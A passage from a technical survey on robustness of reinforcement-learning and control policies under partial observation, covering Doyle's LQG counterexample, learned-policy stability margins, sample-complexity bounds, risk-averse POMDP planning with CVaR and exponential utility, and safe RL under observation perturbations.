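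The filter is the weak point because it predicts the effect of each action using the assumed gain. If the real gain differs, the prediction is wrong by an amount proportional to the action. The controller then acts on the wrong estimate, and those actions cause further errors. A controller that measures the whole state doesn't need this prediction.

The sensor noise in this example has exactly the distribution that the designer assumed. But extra gain has the same effect on stability wherever it occurs in the loop, so a sensor that reads 0.1% too high is equivalent to a motor that is 0.1% too strong. For q = σ = 1000, either one makes the loop unstable, even though such a small error in the sensing model would be negligible in most belief calculations.

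### What policy search finds on Doyle's example

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, treated a sampled version of Doyle's example as an RL problem, with q = σ = 1000 and a reading every 0.1 seconds. Their policy was a small linear controller with two memory variables and four adjustable parameters, and they chose its form without using knowledge of A, B or C. They took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random settings of the parameters. The following table compares the best result with the exact optimum.

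| Controller | Average cost | Gain factors tolerated | Phase change tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG optimum | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° |
| Policy search | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331° |

The learned policy has a cost 8.3% above the optimum and is somewhat less fragile, but a gain increase of 1.1% still makes it unstable. At a crossover frequency of 5 radians per second, a phase margin of 0.331 degrees would correspond to an extra delay of about 1.2 milliseconds. A longer search would probably make the policy more fragile, because as its cost approaches the minimum, its stability margins approach the optimum's smaller margins.

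RL normally estimates costs and gradients from many simulated runs. Venkataraman and Seiler instead calculated both exactly by solving equations for the long-run variances of a linear system. Their result therefore describes what such a search would find with unlimited data. The fragility comes from the objective, so collecting more data would not remove it. The test doesn't establish how a neural network with noisy gradients would behave on the same problem.

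A policy with margins this small could work in the simulator but become unstable on the real machine. It could also fail later as parts wear, or on another robot of the same type with slightly different motors.

### Disturbances and model errors need different training

Venkataraman and Seiler report that training the policy with stronger disturbances, which a designer might do to make it more robust, reduces the margins on Doyle's example. The formula for the continuous-time version shows why, because more process noise increases the optimal filter gain d and so lowers the permitted gain increase 1/(df). The size of the process noise doesn't depend on the policy's action, but the effect of a wrong input gain is proportional to it, so strong reactions help against the noise but make the gain error more harmful.

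The result depends on how the noise enters the system. In Doyle's example, a single disturbance pushes both state variables at once. In a technique called loop transfer recovery, the designer improves robustness by giving the filter a deliberately wrong noise model, with a very strong disturbance at the input, where the actions enter. The filter then relies less on its prediction of what each action does, and the margins approach those of LQR. In the continuous-time example with q = 1, raising this fictitious noise from 1 to 10¹² increases the phase margin from about 9 to 61 degrees.

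Venkataraman and Seiler's own remedy needs no model. During training they multiply every action by 1 + δ, where δ is a new random number between −b and b for each run. A policy that is stable only at the nominal gain then fails in many training runs, and the high cost of those runs leads the search to avoid it. They tried values of b up to 0.4, with 20 repetitions each. The margins increased with b, but so did the cost at the nominal gain, so a designer can use b to trade performance for margin. They support the method with numerical results and do not prove that a given b guarantees a given margin.

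Their second example is a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped vibration at 10. They report its disk margin, a number m such that the loop tolerates all combined gain and phase changes inside a disk spanning the gains from 1/m to m. The LQG optimum has a disk margin of 1.0091. In 25 searches without perturbations, the learned policies had costs 4% to 18% above the optimum and disk margins from 1.0131 to 1.31. Some of these policies tolerate a gain change of about 1% and others about 30%, but their costs are similar, so a designer who looked only at the reward would have little chance of telling them apart. Input perturbations again raised both the margins and the cost.

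### How much data a fragile problem needs

Lee and colleagues asked whether fragile LQG problems are also hard to learn. In their setting, a learner receives N recorded runs of an unknown linear system and has to produce a controller from them. For any learning algorithm, once N is large enough, the expected excess cost over the optimal controller is at least

Tr(H F⁻¹) / (4N)

for some system in any small neighbourhood of the one under study. (Without the neighbourhood, an algorithm could ignore the data and happen to return the right controller.) H measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer uses slightly wrong parameters. F is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one recorded run determines the parameters. Tr, the trace, adds up the contributions of the different parameters.

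With a single unknown parameter, the lower bound on the excess cost is H/(4NF). The data determine the parameter with a variance of about 1/(NF), and an error e in the estimate raises the cost by about He²/2. Estimating the parameter and then designing the controller as if the estimate were exact therefore gives an average excess cost of H/(2NF) for large N. This is twice the lower bound, so another algorithm could reduce the excess cost by at most about half.

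Giving the policy a stack of past readings does not avoid the bound, because the bound already allows the controller to use its whole history. However, the bound assumes a linear controller that stops learning once it is in use.

Lee and colleagues then calculated H and F for systems in which one quantity makes the problem arbitrarily hard.

| System | Limit | Sensitivity H | Information F | Lower bound grows as |
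|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of Doyle's example | σ → 0 | 2048/σ^1.5 | constant | 1/σ^1.5 |
| Reading that first moves the wrong way | ξ → 0 | at least of order 1/ξ⁷ | at most of order 1/ξ³ | 1/ξ⁴ |
| Sensor that hides the unknown parameter | s → ∞ | 86s | 18.6/s² | s³ |

In the variant of Doyle's example, σ is both the variance of the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. If σ falls by a factor of 100, the excess cost rises by a factor of 1,000, although the cost of the optimal controller hardly changes. A more accurate sensor and a lower penalty on control effort together make the task harder to learn, because the optimal controller becomes so aggressive that the loop is barely stable. If the sensor measures the whole state, H rises only by a factor of 10. Lee and colleagues found that the excess cost also grows at the faster rate, with a smaller constant, for a system that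 is stable without control.

The second system has an unstable zero, so after an action the reading at first moves away from the value it will eventually reach. As ξ goes to zero, the readings carry less and less information about part of the state. Control becomes harder, and the difficulty of learning grows even faster.

In the third system, the optimal cost settles at 28 while the data become less and less informative. Adding random noise with an amplitude of 100 to the actions during data collection makes the information about 950 times as high, but the information still falls with the square of s.

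In another example, the designer chooses the sensor parameter s. Raising s from 0 to 3 lowers the control cost and the sensitivity, but the learner gathers information more slowly. The best value of s is therefore higher when more data is available, and the best sensor for a finished controller may be a poor one to use during learning.

All these figures assume that the model has the right form. In a variant of the first system, the learner takes one entry of B to be 1 + ε when it is actually 1. The resulting excess cost is proportional to ε²H, and more data does not reduce it.

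### Balancing a stick by sight

Balancing a stick on the hand makes the effect of an unstable zero easy to picture. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, model the hand as a cart of mass M and the stick as a pendulum of mass m and length l. The person watches a point at height l₀ on the stick and reacts after a delay τ. Their limit concerns the worst-case amplification, the largest factor by which the loop magnifies sensor noise at any frequency. Whatever the controller, it is at least

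e^(τp) · |(p + q)/(p − q)|

where p = √((M + m)g/(Ml)) is the rate at which the uncontrolled stick falls and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The second rate, q = √(g/(l − l₀)), belongs to movements of the stick during which the watched point appears to stand still. If the person watches the tip, there are no such movements and the second factor is 1. As the gaze moves down, q falls towards p and the factor grows.

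For a 3.25 kg arm, a light 1-metre stick and a 0.3-second delay, the formula gives a factor of 2.6 when the person watches the tip. Increasing the delay to 0.5 seconds raises the factor to 4.9. With the delay at 0.3 seconds, watching the midpoint gives 16, while watching the tip of a stick half as long gives only 3.9. A badly placed sensor can therefore raise the factor more than a much less stable system does. Leong and Doyle suggest checking this at home with an extendable pointer and a cap that blocks peripheral vision.

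A controller can reduce the amplification at some frequencies, but in an unstable system like this one, doing so increases it at others. Leong and Doyle compare this tradeoff to a waterbed and use it to explain why the sticks people balance sway more as the task gets harder.

*How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tests whether these limits also affect learned controllers. In the simulation, a camera records a pole on a cart, and the upper part of the pole is invisible. The controller has to keep the pole within 15 degrees of vertical and the cart within 0.6 metres of the centre for 10 seconds. It receives either the exact position of the highest visible point or a neural network's estimate of it from depth or colour images.

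Xu and colleagues compared an RL policy with an H∞ controller, a type designed to limit worst-case amplification rather than average cost. The RL policy used the last 200 position estimates, or 4 seconds of history, and the H∞ controller used a linear model fitted to data. The table gives the share of 100 test runs that lasted the full 10 seconds, with RL first and H∞ second. Its second column gives the minimum noise amplification, calculated with their formula for the sampled system.

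| Visible height | Minimum amplification | Exact position | Depth images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100% / 76% | 100% / 66% | 58% / 35% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100% / 57% | 99% / 41% | 1% / 31% |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100% / 26% | 69% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The neural network's errors were small, averaging 0.03% of the measured range (about 0.5 millimetres) for depth images and 0.25% (about 4 millimetres) for colour images. At a visible height of 0.9 metres, RL policies almost always succeed with the smaller error and almost always fail with the larger one. RL also took longer to train when less of the pole was visible, which agrees with the later bound by Lee and colleagues.

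The limit on amplification alone does not explain why RL failed at 0.7 metres, even with exact positions. When Xu and colleagues fitted the linear model to recordings of the full state, the resulting H∞ controller recovered at this height from initial tilts of up to 6.5 degrees, or 6.3 degrees with colour images. Test runs started at less than 3 degrees. So workable controllers exist for this sensor, and much of the difficulty seems to be in learning them from partial readings.

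### Robust design and transfer from simulation

Other proofs give guarantees for controllers designed from the start to handle sensing errors. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) considers a system with well-understood dynamics and a learned map from camera images to positions. Such a map is reliable only near the states in its training data, so the method uses a robust controller that keeps the system close to those states, where the bound on the map's error holds. The guarantee covers even adversarial noise, but it depends on that error bound being correct.

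Robustness again reduces performance under normal conditions. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that this trade-off is unavoidable in its setting, where the designer estimates the sensor's noise statistics from a finite training set. An estimator optimized for accuracy under those statistics tends to perform poorly when the real sensor's statistics differ. Larger and more varied training data make the estimator more robust but limit its accuracy when the sensor behaves as expected.

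A policy can also adapt to the real system while it runs. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) considers a designer who has a set of LQG simulators and doesn't know which one matches reality. Robust adversarial training picks the policy that minimizes the worst shortfall relative to the best policy for each simulator. The policy may depend on its full history, so it can infer from its readings which system it is controlling.

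Hu and colleagues prove that this policy's total excess cost in the real world grows at most with the square root of the number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, a task four times as long has about twice the total excess cost and half the excess per step. No policy can achieve a better growth rate in general. The proof also shows that a short window of recent readings can be enough, because the influence of older readings on the belief fades exponentially.

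The theorem requires the real system to be linear, to be in the set of simulators and to be stable without control, which excludes both Doyle's original example and the stick. Its growth rate also omits constants that depend on the system. Lee and colleagues' stable example suggests that these constants can be very large, so a favourable growth rate does not guarantee a small loss in a task of realistic length. The theorem also assumes that the worst-case policy has already been found, although finding it may require a great deal of computation.

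### How far the linear results reach

LQG is a special case of RL under partial observation, so Doyle's counterexample rules out any general guarantee that reward-maximising policies have good stability margins. The counterexample does not show how common such cases are. Lee and colleagues call their version contrived, but point out that similar sensitivity occurs in systems that respond much more strongly in some directions than in others.

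The stick-balancing limit also applies to nonlinear controllers, including neural networks, as long as the tilt stays small. The linear design is no longer valid at larger tilts. Even with the whole pole visible and a model fitted to full-state data, Xu and colleagues' H∞ controllers recovered only from tilts of up to about 9 degrees.

Good stability margins do not guarantee clearance either, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and will eventually push an LQG loop's state beyond any fixed distance from its target.

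## Risk-averse objectives under partial observation

A risk-averse agent usually has to track its past losses as well as its belief about the hidden state. If it can't observe those losses, it has to estimate them together with the hidden state. Both the form of this memory and the protection against a wrong sensing model depend on the risk measure.

### Why the belief is not enough

With a general utility function, an agent that can see the true state needs to track only that state, its accumulated cost and, if costs are discounted, the accumulated discount factor. Laschos and colleagues credit this result to Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder (2014).

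When the state is hidden, tracking one extra number may not be enough to compute CVaR. Suppose a delivery robot is equally likely to be on the left or the right side of a corridor. There is a 50% chance that it has already damaged its cargo, a loss of 5, and its next move will lose another 5 if it is on the left. If the cargo is damaged only when the robot is on the left, the total loss is either 10 or 0. If it is damaged only when the robot is on the right, the total is always 5. The belief about the position, the distribution of past losses and the mean total are the same in both cases, but CVaR at the 50% level is 10 in the first and 5 in the second.

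In 2017, Bäuerle and Rieder replaced the belief with a probability distribution over pairs of state and accumulated cost. Because the cost can be any real number, this distribution has infinitely many dimensions. A common solution is to assume that the agent observes its costs. For example, *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) requires states with the same observation to give the same reward, and adds the time and the accumulated reward to the state. The assumption fails for damage that the sensors don't detect.

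### Exponential utility and the modified belief

Exponential utility needs no separate record of past costs, because the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(λ(past + future)) = exp(λ · past) · exp(λ · future)

Past costs therefore act only as weights on the states that the system may now be in. For a cost c(s, a), the modified belief σ follows

σ′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · exp(λc(s, a)) · σ(s)

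This is the ordinary belief update with one extra factor, which weights each state by the exponential of the cost incurred there. Zhang, Chen and Huang (2024), in *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation*, call σ the risk belief. (They use rewards instead of costs, so their risk parameter is negative for a risk-averse agent, and they also scale each update in a way that does not affect decisions.)

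Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pump is running dry. A dry pump stays dry and wears by 10 units per step, which no sensor measures, while a normal pump does not wear. With λ = 0.1, each step multiplies the weight of "dry" by e, or about 2.7. Without any readings, the ordinary belief in "dry" stays at 10%, but the share of the modified belief assigned to "dry" rises to 23% after one step, 45% after two and 69% after three. The agent will therefore accept a larger penalty to switch the pump off as time passes, although the pump is no more likely to be dry. An operator who wants to know the probability that the pump is dry still needs the ordinary belief.

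A reading changes the odds of "dry" by the same factor in both beliefs. If a detector that is right 90% of the time reports "normal" after the first step, it divides those odds by 9, so the ordinary belief in "dry" falls to 1.2% and the modified one to 3.2%. It takes about 22 units of unmeasured wear to cancel one "normal" reading. If the detector is actually right only 70% of the time, the correct factor is 2.3, and the agent underestimates the odds of "dry" by a factor of 3.9. One step of wear raises the odds in the modified belief by a factor of only 2.7, which is too little to offset the error from this one reading.

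Laschos and colleagues extend the method to utility functions that are sums of exponentials, with one modified belief and one running cost for each exponential. This representation can be much smaller than a distribution over states and costs. With 10 hidden states and two exponentials, the modified beliefs contain 20 weights, whereas a distribution over the same states and 100 cost levels has 1,000 entries. Such sums can approximate many other utility functions. If the approximation is accurate to within ε, its optimal policy achieves an expected utility within 2ε of the best possible under the original function. The method applies only to problems with finitely many steps and states.

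### CVaR of the total and the budget variable

CVaR of a total cost C can be written as a minimisation over a threshold w:

CVaR_α(C) = min over w of { w + (1/α) · E[max(C − w, 0)] }

In the delivery example from the first section, the fast policy lost nothing in 90 of 100 runs, 10 units in 8 runs and 50 units in 2. At the 5% level, the expression in brackets is 36 for w = 0, 26 for w = 10 and 50 for w = 50. The minimum, 26, equals the CVaR calculated earlier.

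The threshold w works like a budget. The agent subtracts each loss from it, and at the end receives a penalty of 1/α for each unit of total loss above w. For a fixed w, this is an ordinary expected-loss problem, except that the state also includes the remaining budget. The designer solves it for many values of w and picks the one that gives the lowest value of the whole expression. If the agent observes its losses, it needs only its belief about the original state and the remaining budget. Otherwise, it needs a joint belief over the two.

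Once the budget is gone, every further unit of loss adds equally to the objective, so the agent minimises the expected remaining loss. A policy that is optimal for CVaR of the total can therefore become risk-neutral after a bad start. As long as the budget is certain to cover all remaining losses, the agent also has no reason to avoid small ones. Both behaviours are consistent with the objective, but a designer who expects equal caution throughout a run may not want them.

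### CVaR at every step

Searching over budgets and histories is expensive, so planners often apply CVaR within each step instead. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, use the recursion

Q(b, a) = c(b, a) + γ · CVaR_α[V(b′)]

where b′ is the next belief, which depends on the next reading, V(b′) is the expected cost from there on, calculated by the same rule, and c(b, a) is the immediate cost averaged over the current belief. This is iterated CVaR. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, reverse the two operations, taking CVaR of the immediate cost over the current belief and the ordinary average over future beliefs.

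These objectives can assign different values to the same outcomes. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of losing 1 unit. At the 20% level, half of the worst fifth of outcomes are losses, so CVaR is 0.5. Now add an early signal that splits the cases evenly into one group with a 20% chance of loss and one with none. CVaR is 1 after the bad signal, because losses fill the whole worst fifth, and 0 after the good one. Iterated CVaR applies CVaR again to these two equally likely values. The worst fifth of them are all 1, so iterated CVaR rises from 0.5 to 1, the same as for a guaranteed loss of 1 unit, although neither the policy nor the outcomes changed.

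This calculation assumes that the agent observes at the end whether the loss occurred. If it doesn't, the recursion above uses the average cost under the belief, and iterated CVaR rises from 0.1 to 0.2 instead. The table also includes a perfect early signal, which reveals at once whether the loss will occur. The policy ignores the signal in every row.

| Early signal | Mean loss | CVaR of the total loss | Iterated CVaR, loss observed | Iterated CVaR, loss unobserved | CVaR of the immediate cost |
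|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Partial | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Perfect | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An engineer who used iterated CVaR to compare these sensors could conclude that the partial signal is worse than none. With unobserved losses, the ranking would even favour having no sensor, because an agent without readings has the same belief in every run, so its costs appear not to vary. With CVaR of the immediate cost, by contrast, a perfect sensor makes the agent risk-neutral, because it removes all uncertainty about the current state and the objective becomes the ordinary average.

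"CVaR of the total" can also mislead in this respect. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* defines the total as a sum of step costs, each averaged over the belief at that step. In the example, this gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the same values as iterated CVaR with an unobserved loss. Only CVaR of the losses that actually occur is the same in all three rows.

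Information can also worsen an agent's iterated CVaR when the agent acts on it. Suppose the agent can abort after the bad signal and take a guaranteed loss of 0.6. Continuing has an iterated CVaR of 1, so the agent aborts, and its iterated CVaR at the start is 0.6, compared with 0.5 without any signal. If the agent instead minimizes the CVaR of its total loss, its best plan is to ignore the signal, which keeps the CVaR at 0.5.

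However, an agent that follows this plan will want to abort after all if it recalculates its CVaR after the bad signal, because continuing now has a value of 1. Iterated CVaR avoids such reversals, which is a good reason to use it for planning. To compare sensors, an engineer can run the finished policy for each and apply the same risk measure to the actual total losses.

### Protection against a wrong sensing model

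CVaR at level α can also be defined as the largest possible mean loss when each outcome's probability can change to anything up to 1/α times its assumed value. Putting all the probability on the worst fraction α of outcomes gives this maximum. So if the true probability of every possible run is at most 1/α times the assumed one, the true mean loss can't exceed the calculated CVaR. At the 20% level, this covers true probabilities up to five times the assumed ones.

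In the road example, if the designer assumes the 90% detector but the vehicle carries the 70% one, the true chance of an obstacle after a "clear" reading is 4.5%, or 3.7 times the assumed 1.2%. With a loss of 100 for a collision, the true mean loss is 4.5. CVaR under the assumed model is at least that high at any level up to about 27%. It is 4.9 at 25% and 2.4 at 50%.

At the 5% level, the assumed model gives a CVaR of 24, which is well above the true mean but far below the true CVaR of 91. To avoid underestimating the true CVaR at level β when the assumed model's probabilities may be up to k times too low, the designer has to calculate CVaR at level β/k. Here k is 3.7, so the level is 5%/3.7, or about 1.3%, and the assumed model then gives a CVaR of 91.

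The protection also weakens as readings accumulate. If the detector misses obstacles 30% of the time instead of the assumed 10%, each missed reading makes the true sequence three times as likely as assumed. Two misses make it 9 times as likely, and three make it 27 times as likely. CVaR of the total at the 5% level covers a factor of up to 20, so it allows for two misses in a row but not three. For the detector that missed 2 of 20 test obstacles, the upper end of the confidence interval was 3.2 times the estimated miss rate. Covering an error of that size requires a CVaR level of at most 31% for one reading and about 3% for three consecutive readings.

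If the assumed probability of an event is zero, multiplying it by 1/α still gives zero. A designer whose sensing model omits the possibility of mud on the lens therefore can't compensate by choosing a smaller α.

Applying CVaR at every step changes which errors it protects against. The iterated-CVaR recursion averages the immediate cost over the current belief, so after a "clear" reading that makes this belief incorrect, it gives the vehicle an expected collision loss of 1.2 at every α, although the true mean is 4.5. CVaR of the immediate cost at the 10% level is 12.2, which covers the true mean. Iterated CVaR instead protects against errors in the predicted probabilities of the next readings, up to a factor of 1/α at each step. Over five steps at the 20% level, the combined factor can reach 3,125, so the result can be extremely pessimistic about future sensor readings while leaving an incorrect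 belief about the current state uncorrected.

Exponential utility has no fixed limit of this kind. For any true distribution, the true mean loss is at most the exponential utility under the assumed model plus D/λ, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the assumed one. After a "clear" reading, D is 0.027 for the two detectors. With λ = 0.01, the utility is 2.1 and D/λ is 2.7, so the bound is 4.8, close to the true mean loss of 4.5. If the assumed model gives zero probability to an event that can occur, D is infinite, so this bound doesn't cover such events either.

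### Planning with a known model

A planner computes actions from transition and observation probabilities that the designer supplies. In 2020, Ahmadi and colleagues studied POMDP planning with coherent risk measures, a family that includes CVaR.

Two years before that, Chatterjee and colleagues developed RAMCP, an online planner that chooses each action during the run. It maximises the expected reward on condition that the total reward reaches a threshold with at least a given probability. The best policy may have to randomise between actions. For example, if the permitted failure probability is 10% and a profitable action fails 20% of the time, a deterministic policy can't use that action, but a randomised one can use it half the time.

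Stopping such a search early can make a policy look safer than it is. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the permitted failure probability is 2/3. An earlier algorithm, RAO*, estimates a risk of 1/4 for a policy whose real risk is 3/4, because it treats an unexplored branch as risk-free. RAMCP uses an upper bound on the risk, which starts at 1 and falls only as the search finds enough runs that reach the threshold.

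Pariente and Indelman's two 2026 planning methods represent the belief by particles, which are weighted guesses of the state. Both modify POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, standard planners that build a tree of simulated actions and readings. Pariente and Indelman present the iterated version as the first online planning method for risk-averse POMDPs, but RAMCP already handled a probabilistic risk constraint in 2018.

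The iterated version replaces the average over next beliefs with CVaR at every branch of the tree. It also needs a new rule for choosing which actions to explore, because the usual rule relies on error bounds for averages. Pariente and Indelman prove that the estimated values converge as the number of sampled next beliefs grows, but their error bound contains a factor that grows roughly as (1/α)ⁿ, where n is the number of remaining steps. With 10 steps left, this factor is 55 for the ordinary average and about 1.2 billion for α = 0.1, so the bound is too loose to give any practical assurance at the settings used in the experiments.

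The iterated planners ran with α = 0.1, 10 steps of lookahead and 4 seconds of computing time per decision. In LaserTag, a robot with noisy range readings pursues a moving target. In LightDark, the accuracy of the position readings depends on where the robot is. Over 200 runs per planner, the risk-averse version of POMCPOW reduced the estimated iterated CVaR by 17% on LaserTag and 35% on LightDark, and the risk-averse version of PFT-DPW reduced it by 37% on LaserTag and 51% on LightDark. These estimates are rough because they covered only three steps ahead and used five sampled next beliefs per branch, so the worst tenth was just the worst sample. They also don't measure collisions.

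The immediate-cost version changes only how the planner calculates an action's cost, so any planner for expected costs can use it. With 10 steps remaining, the corresponding factor in its sampling error is 55 for any α. A factor of 1/α appears once, in a separate bound on the difference between the particle belief and the true belief. Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that their experiments used 200 particles, fewer than this bound requires.

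They compared the ordinary, iterated and immediate-cost versions in 500 runs each on four tasks: new versions of LightDark and LaserTag, pushing an object past an obstacle, and a PacMan game with two ghosts. The table gives the average number of dangerous encounters per run, with POMCPOW first and PFT-DPW second.

| Task | Ordinary | Iterated CVaR | CVaR of the immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark, obstacle hits | 2.28 / 2.16 | 0.31 / 0.97 | 0.45 / 0.61 |
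| Pushing, collisions | 2.79 / 2.83 | 2.18 / 3.60 | 1.66 / 1.78 |
| LaserTag, steps in danger areas | 4.03 / 2.38 | 0.02 / 1.59 | 0.04 / 0.14 |
| PacMan, ghost collisions | 0.90 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.53 |

The immediate-cost version had fewer dangerous encounters than the ordinary one in every comparison. With POMCPOW, iterated CVaR had even fewer on LightDark, but on LaserTag its count was too close to the immediate-cost version's to tell which was better. These counts are stronger evidence than Pariente and Indelman's main score, which is the immediate-cost objective itself. Each planner calculates that score from its own belief, and Pariente and Indelman tuned every planner's settings to minimise it.

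In the pushing task, the immediate-cost version had fewer collisions partly because it reached the goal less often. With POMCPOW, its goal rate was 33%, compared with 64% for the ordinary planner. Dividing collisions by the goal rate gives 4.4 collisions per completed task for the ordinary planner, 5.0 for the immediate-cost version and 3.1 for iterated CVaR, which reached the goal in 71% of runs. A less extreme α might give a better compromise between avoiding collisions and reaching the goal.

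The experiments also don't isolate the effect of imperfect sensing, because the penalties are random in all four tasks. In LaserTag's danger areas, the robot gains 10 units with 90% probability and loses 90 otherwise, which averages to zero. An ordinary planner therefore has no reason to avoid these areas, even with perfect knowledge of the robot's position. Pariente and Indelman also varied α and the number of particles, but testing protection against sensing errors would require giving the planner a different sensing model from the simulated robot's.

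### Learning when the hidden states are revealed afterwards

In reinforcement learning, the agent has to estimate the transition and observation probabilities from experience. Zhang and colleagues make this tractable with hindsight observations, which reveal the hidden states at the end of each episode. During the episode, the policy still acts only on sensor readings. This setting suits training in a simulator, which records the true states, but on a real vehicle the true states would have to come from another source, such as a more accurate reference sensor.

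The algorithm uses the revealed states to count how often each state produced each reading and how often each action led from one state to another. It then calculates the modified beliefs from these counts, plans the best policy for exponential utility, and runs it for one episode. During planning, a bonus raises the estimated value of rarely visited states and actions, so the algorithm is risk-averse about known randomness but optimistic about what it has not yet tried. The guarantee doesn't limit accidents during learning.

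The guarantee concerns regret, the sum over all K episodes of the difference between the best achievable exponential utility and that of the policy used. For H steps per episode, S states, A actions, O possible readings and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the regret is, with high probability, at most of order

(exp(λH) − 1)/(λH) · H^2.5 · √(K S² A O)

apart from logarithmic factors. Because it grows with the square root of K, the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the first factor, which is the price of risk aversion.

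| λH | Risk factor in the regret | Factor in the number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 29 | 870 |
| 10 | 2,200 | 4.9 million |

The exponential growth is partly inherent to the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a lower bound for agents that can see the state, and it also grows exponentially in λH, with half the exponent. A strongly risk-averse objective depends on rare bad runs, and the learner needs many episodes to estimate how often they occur.

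Unlike the guarantee for weakly revealing sensors, this guarantee has no term for how informative the readings are. In the combination lock with 4 actions and 20 steps, an agent without hindsight may have to try billions of sequences. If the agent sees the hidden states after each attempt, it knows at which step it first went wrong and can rule out one action there, so it finds the right sequence after at most 57 failures. Even with this hindsight, a poor sensor still limits how well the best policy can perform.

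With hindsight labels, the learner can also estimate the real sensor's error rates, which a fixed sensing model doesn't provide. The estimate is valid for the conditions in which the agent collected the data, provided the labels are correct. If the reference sensor misses the same obstacles as the ordinary one, the learned model will represent those obstacles as empty road.

As with weakly revealing sensors, computation is a difficulty as well as the number of episodes, because the algorithm plans exactly over every possible history of actions and readings. With 3 actions and 5 possible readings, there are about 577 billion histories of 10 steps.

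## Worst-case sensing errors and constraint violations

CVaR and exponential utility protect against errors in the assumed probabilities of readings. Other methods assume no probabilities, only a limit on the size of each error, and search for the most harmful errors within that limit. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to constrained RL, which limits the expected constraint cost. Most earlier work on worst-case observation errors had measured only the loss of reward.

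In their setting, sensing errors don't change the true state, but they can shift each number in the policy's reading by up to ε. The errors can vary from step to step and depend on the state.

### Why the best policy has no slack

In many constrained problems, some policy that breaks the limit on expected cost, for example by driving faster, earns more reward than any policy that respects it. Liu and colleagues call such problems tempting. They prove that the optimal constrained policy in a tempting problem has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit, so its constraint slack is zero.

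The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the cost limit is 5 and the policy assumed to be optimal earns a reward of 500 at a cost of 2, while a faster policy earns 600 at a cost of 50. A new policy could choose between them at random at the start of each run, picking the faster one 6.25% of the time. Its average cost would be 0.9375 × 2 + 0.0625 × 50 = 5, which is within the limit, and its average reward would be 506.25, so the first policy was not optimal.

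Besides temptation, the lemma requires a policy class that allows this kind of mixing, in which the policy remembers the result of the coin flip. Liu and colleagues remark that mixing is often unnecessary because a connected set of achievable reward and cost pairs is enough, but this condition is too weak. For example, if the reward falls as the cost rises from 2 to 5 and only then starts to climb, the best permitted policy without mixing still has a cost of 2. However, an agent that sees the true state and may randomise its actions freely does not need the coin, because for every mixture, some policy of this kind has the same discounted reward and cost, though a small neural network may be unable to represent it.

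The lemma doesn't depend on what the policy observes. If training uses a noisy sensor, the optimal policy reaches its cost limit under that sensing model, so any difference in the real sensor that raises the cost violates the constraint.

Trained policies are not exactly optimal. In the experiments described below, the cost limit was 5, and policies from ordinary training had average costs between 0 and 4.6 on clean readings. They therefore had some slack, although the objective did not reward it.

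### How much constraint cost an error can add

Zero slack means that any increase in cost breaks the limit, but the size of the increase depends on how strongly the policy reacts to a wrong reading. Liu and colleagues measure this with a Lipschitz constant L. If two readings differ by ε, the total variation between the policy's action probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most Lε. A smoother policy has a smaller L. For a policy that meets its limit on clean readings, errors of up to ε at every step can raise the expected discounted cost above the limit by at most

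2LεCₘ · (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) · (p + γ/(1 − γ))

Here Cₘ is the maximum cost per step, γ is the discount factor, and p is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The last factor accounts for the harm from one wrong action by adding the chance of an immediate violation to the cost of a violation at every later step. The rest of the formula accounts for how often errors change the action and how they shift the states the policy visits.

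With L = 1, ε = 0.01, Cₘ = 1 and p = 0.1, the bound at a discount factor of 0.9 allows about 2.5 units of extra cost, while a policy that violated the constraint at every step would have a total cost of 10. At 0.99, the bound allows about 983 units, but the highest possible total is 100, so the bound provides no information. For the same L, the bound at 0.99 falls below 100 only if ε is about 0.0025 or less.

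Even the bound of 2.5 is less useful than it looks, because if the probability of entering an unsafe state is at most 0.1 everywhere, the expected cost can't exceed 0.1 per step, or 1 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. The bound is more informative when p is close to 1, since it then rises only to 2.7 out of a possible 10. Liu and colleagues infer from the term p that a policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. That is sensible advice, but the formula gives it little support, because reducing p from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the bound by only 1%.

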